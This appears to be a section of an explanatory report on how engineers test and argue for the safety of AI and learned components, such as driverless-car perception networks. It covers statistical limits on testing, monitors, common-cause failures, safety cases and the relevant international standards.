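Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5 per cent for some value of p, a clean test would be a surprising result, and engineers can rule out that value with 95 per cent confidence. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

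(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

For example, 3,000 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The rule also works for time, so t failure-free hours give a limit of about 3 ÷ t failures per hour. A component whose true failure rate equals the limit would still pass such a test one time in twenty.

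| Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running nonstop | 1,000 vehicles running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (loosest for SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (loosest for SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (strictest for SIL 4) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

One failure during the test raises the first requirement from 300,000 hours to about 474,000.

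Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the strictest limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Even if a critical system fails only 10⁻⁹ times an hour, a fleet of 1,000 airliners has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Miles on the road

Fatal crashes are rare enough to cause the same problem for driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Using 50 per cent confidence, as car makers sometimes do for components, would cut the distance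 to 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than setting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of this size to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, over some 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than theirs.

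Fleets have grown since that report. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously over about six years. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) announced that its cars had passed a million miles with nobody behind the wheel that January. By late 2025 they were driving two million miles a week, a rate at which they would cover 275 million miles in about 2.6 years.

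A year of such driving, 104 million miles, is enough to compare injuries. Human drivers would average about 80 reported injuries over that distance, so a fleet with 40 would be convincingly safer by this measure if it drove on similar roads and reported injuries as fully. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because human drivers would average only 1.1, and a fleet no safer than they are would have about a one-in-three chance of a year without any. These comparisons are also possible only after the public has started sharing the road with the cars.

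### Why testing has limits even for ordinary software

Two papers from 1993 describe the problem for programs without learned parts. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure over ten hours must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A single copy that just met this limit would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

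Some engineers hoped to shorten testing by extrapolating from a program's improvement as they removed its faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after one repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs. At ten inputs a second, however, revealing the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

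Testing can take much less time for systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 16 days. This could suit an emergency shutdown function, but there is no such speedup for a flight controller or a vehicle that estimates distance ten times a second. The tester also has to know the right answer for every input.

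Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test says about the future. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, they found that after t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the component has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. Stronger prior beliefs would give a more favourable forecast, but the forecast would then depend mostly on those beliefs. In one example, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must almost believe that before the test starts.

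A good development process provides some prior evidence, though less than its advocates tend to claim. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of failure, or about 8 per cent, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC's general safety standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini describe a more cautious British guideline for nuclear plants, which did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If they needed a lower risk, they had to add separate protection.

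### What a learned component adds

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and successive camera pictures are far from independent. At ten pictures a second, the driverless vehicle's camera records 36,000 in an hour. Suppose the network judges them all correctly, but the vehicle meets only 40 obstacles in that hour. If the network usually gets an obstacle right or wrong for the whole approach, the test contains about 40 independent trials, and it shows only that the network misjudges fewer than about 7 per cent of obstacles. Counting every picture as a trial would wrongly limit the error rate to 1 in 12,000.

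A test also measures performance on a particular mix of inputs. Suppose the network misjudges half of all high-decked trailers and nothing else. If 1 obstacle in 10,000 is such a trailer, the network is wrong about 1 obstacle in 20,000. Near a timber yard, where 1 in 500 might be such a trailer, it is wrong about 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no method for converting a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. For a network, engineers can recalculate the average error rate if they know the error rate for each kind of obstacle and how common each kind is in the new environment. They will not have either figure for kinds of obstacles they have not thought of.

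Updates put earlier test evidence in doubt. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that confidence in a repair comes only from running the new version for a long time without trouble. The problem is greater with retraining, which can change the network's response to any image. Engineers can preserve some of the evidence by replaying old recordings through the new network to look for new mistakes. But a recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the vehicle had behaved differently.

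Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 was on the road for about 11 weeks before the company began replacing it. At two million miles a week, it would have driven about 22 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would show only that the release's fatality rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 12 times the human benchmark. Anyone who also counts the mileage of earlier releases has to argue that the changes between releases did not matter, and the school-bus violations show how that argument can fail.

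### Components that vary between runs

For a component that can answer the same input differently, the rule shows how little a few passes prove. Suppose a tester gives the calendar agent, which might reveal a private appointment in an email, the same clash 20 times, and it behaves properly every time. The exact form of the rule gives

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14,

so the agent could still reveal the appointment in up to 14 per cent of runs. One failure in the 20 would raise the limit to 22 per cent.

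| Runs of one input, all passed | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

Repeating a test uses up runs that could have covered other inputs. With a budget of 1,000 runs, the tester could try 1,000 different clashes once each, drawn at random from those that users bring. If all passed, the agent's average failure rate would be below about 0.3 per cent. If the tester instead ran 50 randomly drawn clashes 20 times each and every run passed, the failure rate on each one could still be as high as 14 per cent. Almost 6 per cent of all clashes could also be of a kind that fails every time, because the tester sampled only 50.

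Running each input once is therefore the better way to measure average performance. Repeated runs are worthwhile for inputs that engineers already know to be dangerous, where a low average failure rate would not be reassuring.

### Dividing a failure target among parts

Engineers can reduce the testing by using a fault tree to derive a target for each part from the failure rate allowed for the whole system. Each part's target is usually much less demanding than the system's, so a feasible test can check it.

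Such a division produced the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations for Pai's airport sign detector. Pilots still look for "No Entry" signs themselves, so the safety assessment treats a failed warning as minor and allows 10⁻³ failures per flight hour. It allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halves this because an average flight passes two signs.

Pai also calculates how many pictures a test of the network would need. The network may miss a sign in at most 10 per cent of pictures. The sign target would tolerate about 12.4 per cent, and Pai reserves half of the difference, 1.2 percentage points, as a margin for sampling error. To keep the error within that margin 99.9 per cent of the time, a test needs 26,393 independent pictures. Twelve pictures from one approach do not count as twelve independent pictures, so in the worst case the test needs 26,393 approaches.

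The 10 per cent figure assumes that misses on the same approach are independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, but replies that the assumption only sets the requirement, and that engineers must verify the finished component on real, correlated sequences. This defence is fair if they do so, which by the rule of three would take about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. That is feasible because the failure has low severity. If the target were 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, dividing it the same way would make the detector's test impractical.

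A monitor can also take part of the burden off a network. Suppose the vehicle meets 10 obstacles an hour that require braking, and the network misjudges 1 in 1,000. A monitor checks the network and always stops the vehicle in time when it raises an alarm. For its miss rate, take the result of the FAME experiment, in which the monitor overlooked 2 of the network's 31 failures. The rate of unprotected failures is

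10 × 0.001 × 2/31 ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

or one every 1,550 hours. This is 65 times the loosest SIL limit for continuous operation. At the upper end of the experiment's confidence interval, a miss rate of 21 per cent, the result would be three times worse.

To meet the 10⁻⁵ limit with this monitor, the network could misjudge only about 1 obstacle in 64,500. Showing this would take a test of roughly 194,000 obstacles without an error, or 19,400 hours of driving at 10 obstacles an hour. Testing the network and monitor together against the 10⁻⁵ limit would take 300,000 hours.

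### When parts fail together

The saving is real only if the last factor in the product is the probability that the monitor misses a failure given that the network has failed. The 2 in 31 figure estimates this probability, because the experiment counted only runs in which the network had failed. The estimate applies to the road only if failures there resemble those in the simulator. If most failures on real streets are confident mislabellings, like the two that the monitor missed, the monitor will miss most of them.

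Engineers often know only a monitor's error rate over all inputs. If they multiply by that figure, they assume that the network and the monitor fail independently. The assumption is false when a single condition, called a common cause, makes both fail. Suppose that low sun shining into a shared camera causes a tenth of the network's failures and also blinds the monitor. Those failures alone occur 10 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ times an hour, which is 100 times the SIL 1 limit. Improving the monitor's performance in other conditions will not reduce them.

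Two parts that share no equipment can also fail together, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose two separately built networks make no errors on 99 per cent of obstacles and each misjudges a tenth of the remaining 1 per cent. Each is wrong about 1 obstacle in 1,000, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1 in a million. But both misjudge a hard obstacle with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, so both are wrong about 1 obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason why separately written programs fail together.

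Experiments on conventional software support them. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but far more of the failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that separate versions give some increase in reliability over a single version, but the evidence does not justify multiplying their failure rates.

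A test long enough to check each part may be much too short to check whether the parts fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year's test would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joint failures an hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence in unreliable systems but cannot establish it in very reliable ones.

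Designers can reduce the problem by limiting what the parts share. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend using few interacting parts and keeping the ways their failures affect each other simple enough to model.

### Getting more from the same evidence

An average failure rate can hide the conditions in which a component is dangerous, so some researchers estimate the rate separately for each condition. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and updates the estimated failure rate for each situation as new results arrive. If the system assigns an 80 per cent probability to rain, a result counts as 0.8 of a trial for rain and 0.2 for dry weather.

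They tried this on an object detector, using a public dataset of street images labelled by weather and time of day. Each labelled person counted as one trial.

| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The last estimate is slightly higher than 5 ÷ 22 because the method starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The data include only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. For the same reason, the estimated detection rate for such cases is 33 per cent rather than zero, and the method marks it as highly uncertain.

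Even the 22 people in fog give useful evidence. If they were independent trials, the 95 per cent interval for the rate in fog would be 8 to 45 per cent, well below the overall rate of 65 per cent. But several may have appeared in the same picture, which would make that interval too narrow. The overall rate also doesn't measure danger, because it counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly in front of the car.

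CUBICS assumes that the failure rate is constant within each situation. A detector that does badly with dark clothing at night violates this assumption unless the situation descriptions include clothing. But dividing situations more finely soon leaves too little data for each one. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every one would take about 3 million error-free trials. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of situations has to be complete and that the method never discounts old results, so good results from before an update could hide a decline after it.

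Conservative Bayesian inference adds prior evidence to a test while asking the engineer for as little prior belief as possible. Suppose an engineer wants to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour and is already 90 per cent sure, from the design and earlier results, that it is below 10⁻⁶. The method considers every way of filling in the rest of that belief and uses the least favourable one. In this case, the worst possibility puts 90 per cent of the belief at exactly 10⁻⁶ and the other 10 per cent just above 10⁻⁵. After t failure-free hours, the odds that the component meets the limit are

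(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^((10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁶) × t).

Reaching 95 per cent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 83,000 hours of testing instead of 300,000. If the engineer is only 50 per cent sure at the start, the test takes about 327,000 hours, slightly longer than under the rule of three. The saving therefore depends on the initial 90 per cent confidence, and it is hard to see what could justify that confidence for a neural network. The method also cannot make the strictest target practical, since the test would still take 830 million hours with the same 90 per cent confidence in a rate ten times better than 10⁻⁹.

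Simulation can reach rare events sooner by making them more common. Suppose 1 in 10,000 obstacles on the road is a high-decked trailer, and engineers have retrained the network to handle such trailers. They simulate 10,000 obstacles, including 5,000 of these trailers, and the network misjudges 50 of the trailers. Its error rate on trailers is 1 per cent, so on the road trailers would cause 0.01 × 1/10,000 errors per obstacle, or one per million obstacles. A vehicle meeting 10 obstacles an hour would need to drive for 100,000 hours, on average, to produce one such error.

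This estimate assumes that simulated trailers mislead the network as often as real ones do, and that engineers know how common the real ones are. It also covers only the danger the engineers chose to simulate. If the network judged the other 5,000 obstacles correctly, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 6 in 10,000 on its error rate for them, which is 600 times the contribution from trailers. Engineers can lower that limit by simulating a larger number of ordinary obstacles, but the simulator will not produce kinds of obstacles that nobody has put into it.

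## What must a safety case show, and what do standards ask?

Engineers have to combine tests, simulations, hazard analyses and safety layers into one argument that a vehicle is safe, because no test or safety layer can show this on its own. In many industries, they write this argument down as a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation.

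A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "when braking from 15 metres per second on a dry street, the vehicle stops within 30 metres". The evidence might be the records of 200 braking tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects those records to the claim. For instance, if the test vehicle was fully loaded and had worn tyres, other vehicles of the same model should stop at least as quickly. The same number of tests on an empty vehicle with new tyres would be much weaker evidence.

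### The top of a case for the camera-guided vehicle

Suppose the top claim is that, in daylight on mapped town streets, the vehicle fails to brake in time for an obstacle at most once in 100,000 hours, the highest failure rate SIL 1 allows. The vehicle must brake for 10 obstacles an hour, and a radar-based safety layer can override the camera. Engineers might divide the top claim into five smaller ones.

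| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vehicle stops in time if the distance estimate is at most 10% too long | Braking starts at an estimated 33 metres, which allows for that error | Braking tests at full load |
| 2. The estimate is more than 10% too long for at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 | This limits how often the radar layer must act | Tests on separate obstacles |
| 3. When the estimate is too long but in range, the radar layer fails to stop the vehicle at most 1 time in 1,000 | **In-range failures:** the radar does not use the camera's estimate | Radar tests, and reasons why the two should not fail together |
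| 4. The vehicle reaches a safe state when it leaves its ODD | The other evidence applies only inside the ODD | Tests of the map, clock and rain sensor |
| 5. Claims 1 to 4 remain true after every update | Retraining produces a new component | Repeated tests and reports from the road |

The case could look complete without claim 3, because range checks deal with missing and impossible estimates, but they do not cover in-range failures.

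Claim 3 is also hard to support. By the rule of three, showing it directly would take about 3,000 obstacles that the network has misjudged. The network misjudges one every 100 hours, so collecting 3,000 on the road would take 300,000 hours, the same time needed to test the whole vehicle. Engineers can test the radar much faster by placing obstacles in front of it on a track, but they must argue that whatever misleads the camera does not also affect the radar. This argument might fail for the high-decked trailer, because a radar beam at bumper height could pass underneath it.

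### The six stages of AMLAS

Claim 2 concerns only the learned component. Researchers at the University of York published a method for building this part of a case in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of the argument:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers take the safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system and decide which of them the learned component must help to meet.
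2. **Safety requirements.** They restate the component's share in terms that a test can measure. For the vehicle, this includes the 10 per cent limit on overestimates and the rain and light in which it must hold.
3. **Data management.** They specify what the data must contain, then check that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
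4. **Model learning.** Developers train the network, test it and record why they chose this design over others.
5. **Model verification.** Testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers check the network against the requirements, using data that the developers have not used.
6. **Model deployment.** Engineers install the network in the vehicle, test the combination and show that the vehicle can tolerate the errors that remain.

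If the result at one stage is poor, the engineers return to an earlier one. In-range failures can pass through several stages undetected. If the requirement were only that the average error stay below 2 metres, a network could report twice the true distance for one trailer in every thousand obstacles and still pass. Verification catches this error only if the data include such a trailer. The safety case therefore has to address unnoticed overestimates at the deployment stage, where it connects to the radar layer in claim 3.

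AMLAS gives engineers a structure for their evidence but doesn't set a universal threshold for how much is enough. It was written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The distance network fits that description, but an agent that plans its own tool calls does not.

### A 2026 proposal for other AI systems

Lee and colleagues, mostly at the Australian research agency CSIRO, want to extend safety cases to generative AI and agents. They argue that classical cases rely on precise specifications, known failure modes and a design that stays fixed until the next certification. Developers of large AI models often discover what a model can do only after training it. They may also have no agreed right answer to check its output against, and a company that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes.

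Lee and colleagues classify the possible claims, arguments and evidence, and provide templates for combining them. An argument can, for example, demonstrate a property directly, compare the system with an existing one or estimate a risk. Evidence can come from sources such as experiments, expert judgement, mathematical proof and use in the field. They also describe four reusable patterns for discovering capabilities through evaluation, judging added risk when there is no agreed right answer, handling updates, and deciding whether a risk is below an acceptable threshold.

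Comparing an AI system with an existing baseline is useful when nobody can define a correct output, but it can let the baseline's faults carry over. Lee and colleagues note that the people or system used as the baseline may never have been formally certified. Showing that the AI system is no worse than the baseline therefore does not show that either is safe. The vehicle's engineers do not need a comparison for distance, because they can measure the true gap with a laser.

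Lee and colleagues apply their method to an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders. This is a reasonable test of how the method handles updates and cases where no right answer is available, but it does not cover errors that could injure someone within two seconds. They also list repeatability among the foundations of classical safety cases, although the distance network is repeatable and still hard to assure.

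### Confirmation bias and ageing evidence

Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, since people who have to argue that their own system is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. A Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft had a recent safety case when a fire destroyed it over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that caused the fire. Engineers could easily make the same assumption about a neural network that has a high test score and has driven millions of miles without incident.

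Leveson recommends trying instead to show that a system is unsafe. Defenders of safety cases reply that a good case can include this attempt. Bloomfield and Rushby favour recording doubts, called defeaters, beside the claims they threaten, so the authors must resolve each doubt or openly accept it. The radar beam passing under the trailer would be a defeater for claim 3. Independent reviewers can add doubts the authors missed. These remedies reduce the bias, but they do not help if neither the authors nor the reviewers think of the trailer, and an STPA has the same weakness.

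Evidence also becomes more outdated with each model update, including updates that a supplier makes without telling the company using the model. Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that a bad measurement prompts a review. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles from the American safety organisation UL, similarly includes safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the case may be false.

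For Waymo, such an indicator could have been the number of stopped school buses its cars passed per million miles. Cameras on the buses could supply the count without relying on the cars' software. An indicator calculated from the car's own distance estimates would miss failures where those estimates were wrong but within the normal range. Companies can keep their evidence up to date for longer by leaving an old version in service until they have repeated the important tests on the new one, but only if they control the updates.

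### The general standard and its revision

A table of software techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction". It gives no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Engineers can still use the technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees. The entry covers only AI used to correct faults, so it doesn't directly apply to a network that estimates distance. The greater obstacle for such a network is that the standard's other software requirements start from a written specification.

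ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it gives guidance, not requirements. It notes that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, and that mature functional safety standards otherwise do not address it. The report classifies each use of AI by its role, called the usage level, and by how well existing methods can assure the technology. The examples below apply the usage levels to the vehicle.

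| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that reports a dirty radar cover |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that makes automatic decisions | A language model that writes code for the radar layer |
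| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function that does not make automatic decisions | A language model that writes code for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The camera network, if the radar layer protects against its errors |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A program that recommends music to passengers |

The same camera network can therefore be at level C or level A1, depending on whether the safety case relies on it to prevent collisions.

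The report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, but engineers can identify a set that should reduce the risk enough. For Class III, no adequate set is known. According to ISO/IEC, safety should be easier to demonstrate when a known scientific relationship links a model's inputs to its outputs. A small network that corrects a pressure reading for temperature might therefore be in Class I. The distance network would be in Class II if its assessor judged the available tests and monitors sufficient, and in Class III otherwise. The classes help organise this judgement, but assessors could still disagree about it.

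For AI that existing standards cannot cover directly, ISO/IEC divides the work into acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. Engineers choose the properties that matter at each stage and set acceptance criteria for them. ISO/IEC also warns that continuous improvement can undermine earlier verification, as the model's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested.

The next edition of IEC 61508 adopts the technology classes. A 2025 draft of Part 1 covered Class I software, and Class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned specification on AI. It did not cover Class III software. Engineers could still give a SIL to the hardware that ran Class III software, but that SIL would not cover the network's errors.

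Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC. The summary of changes confirms that the scope now clarifies the position of AI, but mentions no detailed requirements for training or testing a network. The list of main changes to Part 3, on software, does not mention AI either. IEC adds requirements there for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), which would be valuable for a network that its maker keeps retraining. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027.

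TS 22440 has the same title as the 2024 report. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards body DIN. The project record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. There was no sign by December that any part had been published. If the new edition of IEC 61508 appears first and keeps the draft's wording, it will refer engineers with Class II software to a document that is not yet available in final form.

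### Road vehicles and aircraft

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) covers any AI method and any vehicle function with safety requirements. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise without a malfunction. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle still do the hazard analysis.

ISO concludes that AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for a standard to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project must instead make its own argument, with evidence about the AI's requirements, data, design and tests. The specification also covers retraining, revalidating and reapproving a model, and re-evaluating the argument during operation. This flexibility is sensible for components as different as an engine controller and a pedestrian detector, but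 it leaves more to assessors' judgment, and two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an opinion article by a safety engineer in the chip industry, describes this as a move from proof towards measured behaviour in representative conditions. But representative driving reveals little about rare dangers, so a safety case needs other evidence for those. The engineer urges car makers to start early because vehicles planned for 2027 and 2028 are already being designed.

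UL 4600, first published in 2020, also relies on a safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, including machine learning, and requires an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for road tests. The list can remind developers of hazards they might forget, though they still have to make a convincing argument for each topic.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how it shares work with people. Its 2024 guidance covers models that stop learning before they enter service and that either assist a person (Level 1) or work with one as part of a team (Level 2). It leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the data were suitable and that the trained model works on inputs it has not seen. In November 2025 it proposed formal specifications based on this work. Pai's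 "No Entry" sign detector would suit this approach because it only warns the crew.

The engineering organisations SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work on AI in aviation in 2019. Their planned process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, would give manufacturers an agreed way to develop machine learning components and present the evidence to regulators.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

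*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine come from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic systems.

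CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to a non-AI system, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. It leaves the choice of thresholds to them. Suppose a model predicts the temperature in a chemical reactor and adjusts the cooling. A threshold that only rejects predictions above 200 degrees would miss a prediction of 150 when the true temperature is 180. The operators could instead return to the conventional controller whenever the prediction differs from a separate thermometer's reading by more than 3 degrees for a minute. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, which would support this kind of threshold.

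CISA says that adding AI inevitably creates new failure states, and that operators should include these in their safety and incident procedures, along with how to bypass or replace the AI. For the reactor, the new states might include a model that keeps running but makes plausible, wrong predictions, or one that a supplier has changed. A written bypass procedure is of little use if staff no longer know how to run the plant without the model. CISA warns about this loss of skill and recommends keeping people involved in important decisions, but notes that problems can escalate before people notice them.

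The guidance is firmest about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It explains that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. This advice appears in a table of risks and is not a legal prohibition. CISA is less negative about other AI, and describes small predictive models that already run on some local controllers for tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state.

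The table compares the main documents. For IEC 61508, the last column describes the evidence required for software in general.

| Sector | Document and status | AI admitted | Evidence requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| General industry | IEC 61508, 2010 edition; revision awaiting publication | AI fault correction not recommended from SIL 2; the 2025 draft covers Class I, and Class II with TS 22440 | Written specification and development methods suited to the SIL |
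| General industry | TR 5469, guidance from 2024; TS 22440 in preparation | Depends on usage level and technology class | Chosen properties and acceptance criteria for data, learning and outputs |
| Road vehicles | PAS 8800, published in 2024 | Any method | A project-specific safety argument, re-evaluated during operation |
| Autonomous vehicles | UL 4600, first published in 2020 | Any method | A safety case, independent assessment and performance indicators |
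| Aviation | EASA guidance from 2024; formal specifications proposed in 2025 | Trained models that assist or work with people | Learning assurance, with human oversight |
| Critical infrastructure | CISA guidance from 2025, voluntary | Mainly predictive models; language models advised against for safety decisions | Testing away from live equipment, monitoring and fallback thresholds |

### Should AI perform safety functions?

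Engineers who want to keep AI out of safety functions can argue that they cannot fully specify a learned component, repair one of its faults in isolation or test it to the strictest failure limits. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore base their strongest claims on conventional guards and exclude the learned component from those claims, which corresponds to usage level C. This position is strong where a conventional alternative exists. If a light beam can stop a robot when someone enters its area, replacing the beam with a learned person detector would make the safety case harder to defend.

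Those who would allow AI in safety functions reply that for some hazards it has no conventional alternative. No simple sensor can tell whether a school bus is loading children. If engineers exclude learned components from safety functions, the vehicle still depends on one to recognise the bus, but nobody has to show that this component meets a safety target. ISO/IEC likewise values AI in safety functions for its potential to provide new ways of reducing risk.

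An imperfect safety function can still prevent many accidents. Suppose a learned detector triggers emergency braking in time to prevent 80 per cent of the collisions a vehicle would otherwise have with pedestrians. It would fall short of SIL 1, which requires a rarely used function to work at least 90 per cent of the time. The detector could also cause harm by braking for pedestrians who are not there, and its designers might weaken other protection because they trust it.

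As a compromise, engineers can install the detector without relying on it in the safety case. They must then show that the vehicle is acceptably safe without the detector and that the detector does not create an unacceptable new danger. For example, conventional software could limit the braking the detector triggers when another vehicle is close behind. This compromise works for a car with an attentive human driver. A driverless car in town cannot be acceptably safe without learned perception, so its makers must either justify relying on AI or keep the car off those streets.

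Graded evidence is easier to defend when failures have limited consequences. Pai could set a testable target for the sign detector because pilots also look for the signs. For a component whose error could kill someone immediately, the same approach may require more evidence than any project can collect. The two sides could therefore agree about the robot's light beam and the sign detector but still disagree about the driverless car.

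### How far the documents reach language models

Several of these documents are broad enough to include language models. PAS 8800 covers any AI method, and according to a description published by BSI, part of TS 22440 applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise. But their more specific guidance concentrates on machine learning, and PAS 8800 devotes a section to requirements for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Engineers can label a picture with the true distance to a trailer, but they cannot prepare one correct answer for every request to an agent that rearranges calendars.

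Standards are easier to apply to a language model that helps write a safety function. TR 5469 explicitly covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions, and engineers can review and test the finished code with conventional methods. If they can verify the code without relying on the model, they don't need to assure the model to the same level.

TR 5469 covers AI in protective equipment and its development, but provides no method for AI used in the information that a manufacturer gives to users. The building-site calculators in Uddin's experiment gave people advice and were not part of any protective equipment, so TR 5469 would offer no method for assuring their answers. Yet a foreman who relied on one to decide whether a trench needed a shield could be in as much danger as the operator of a faulty machine.
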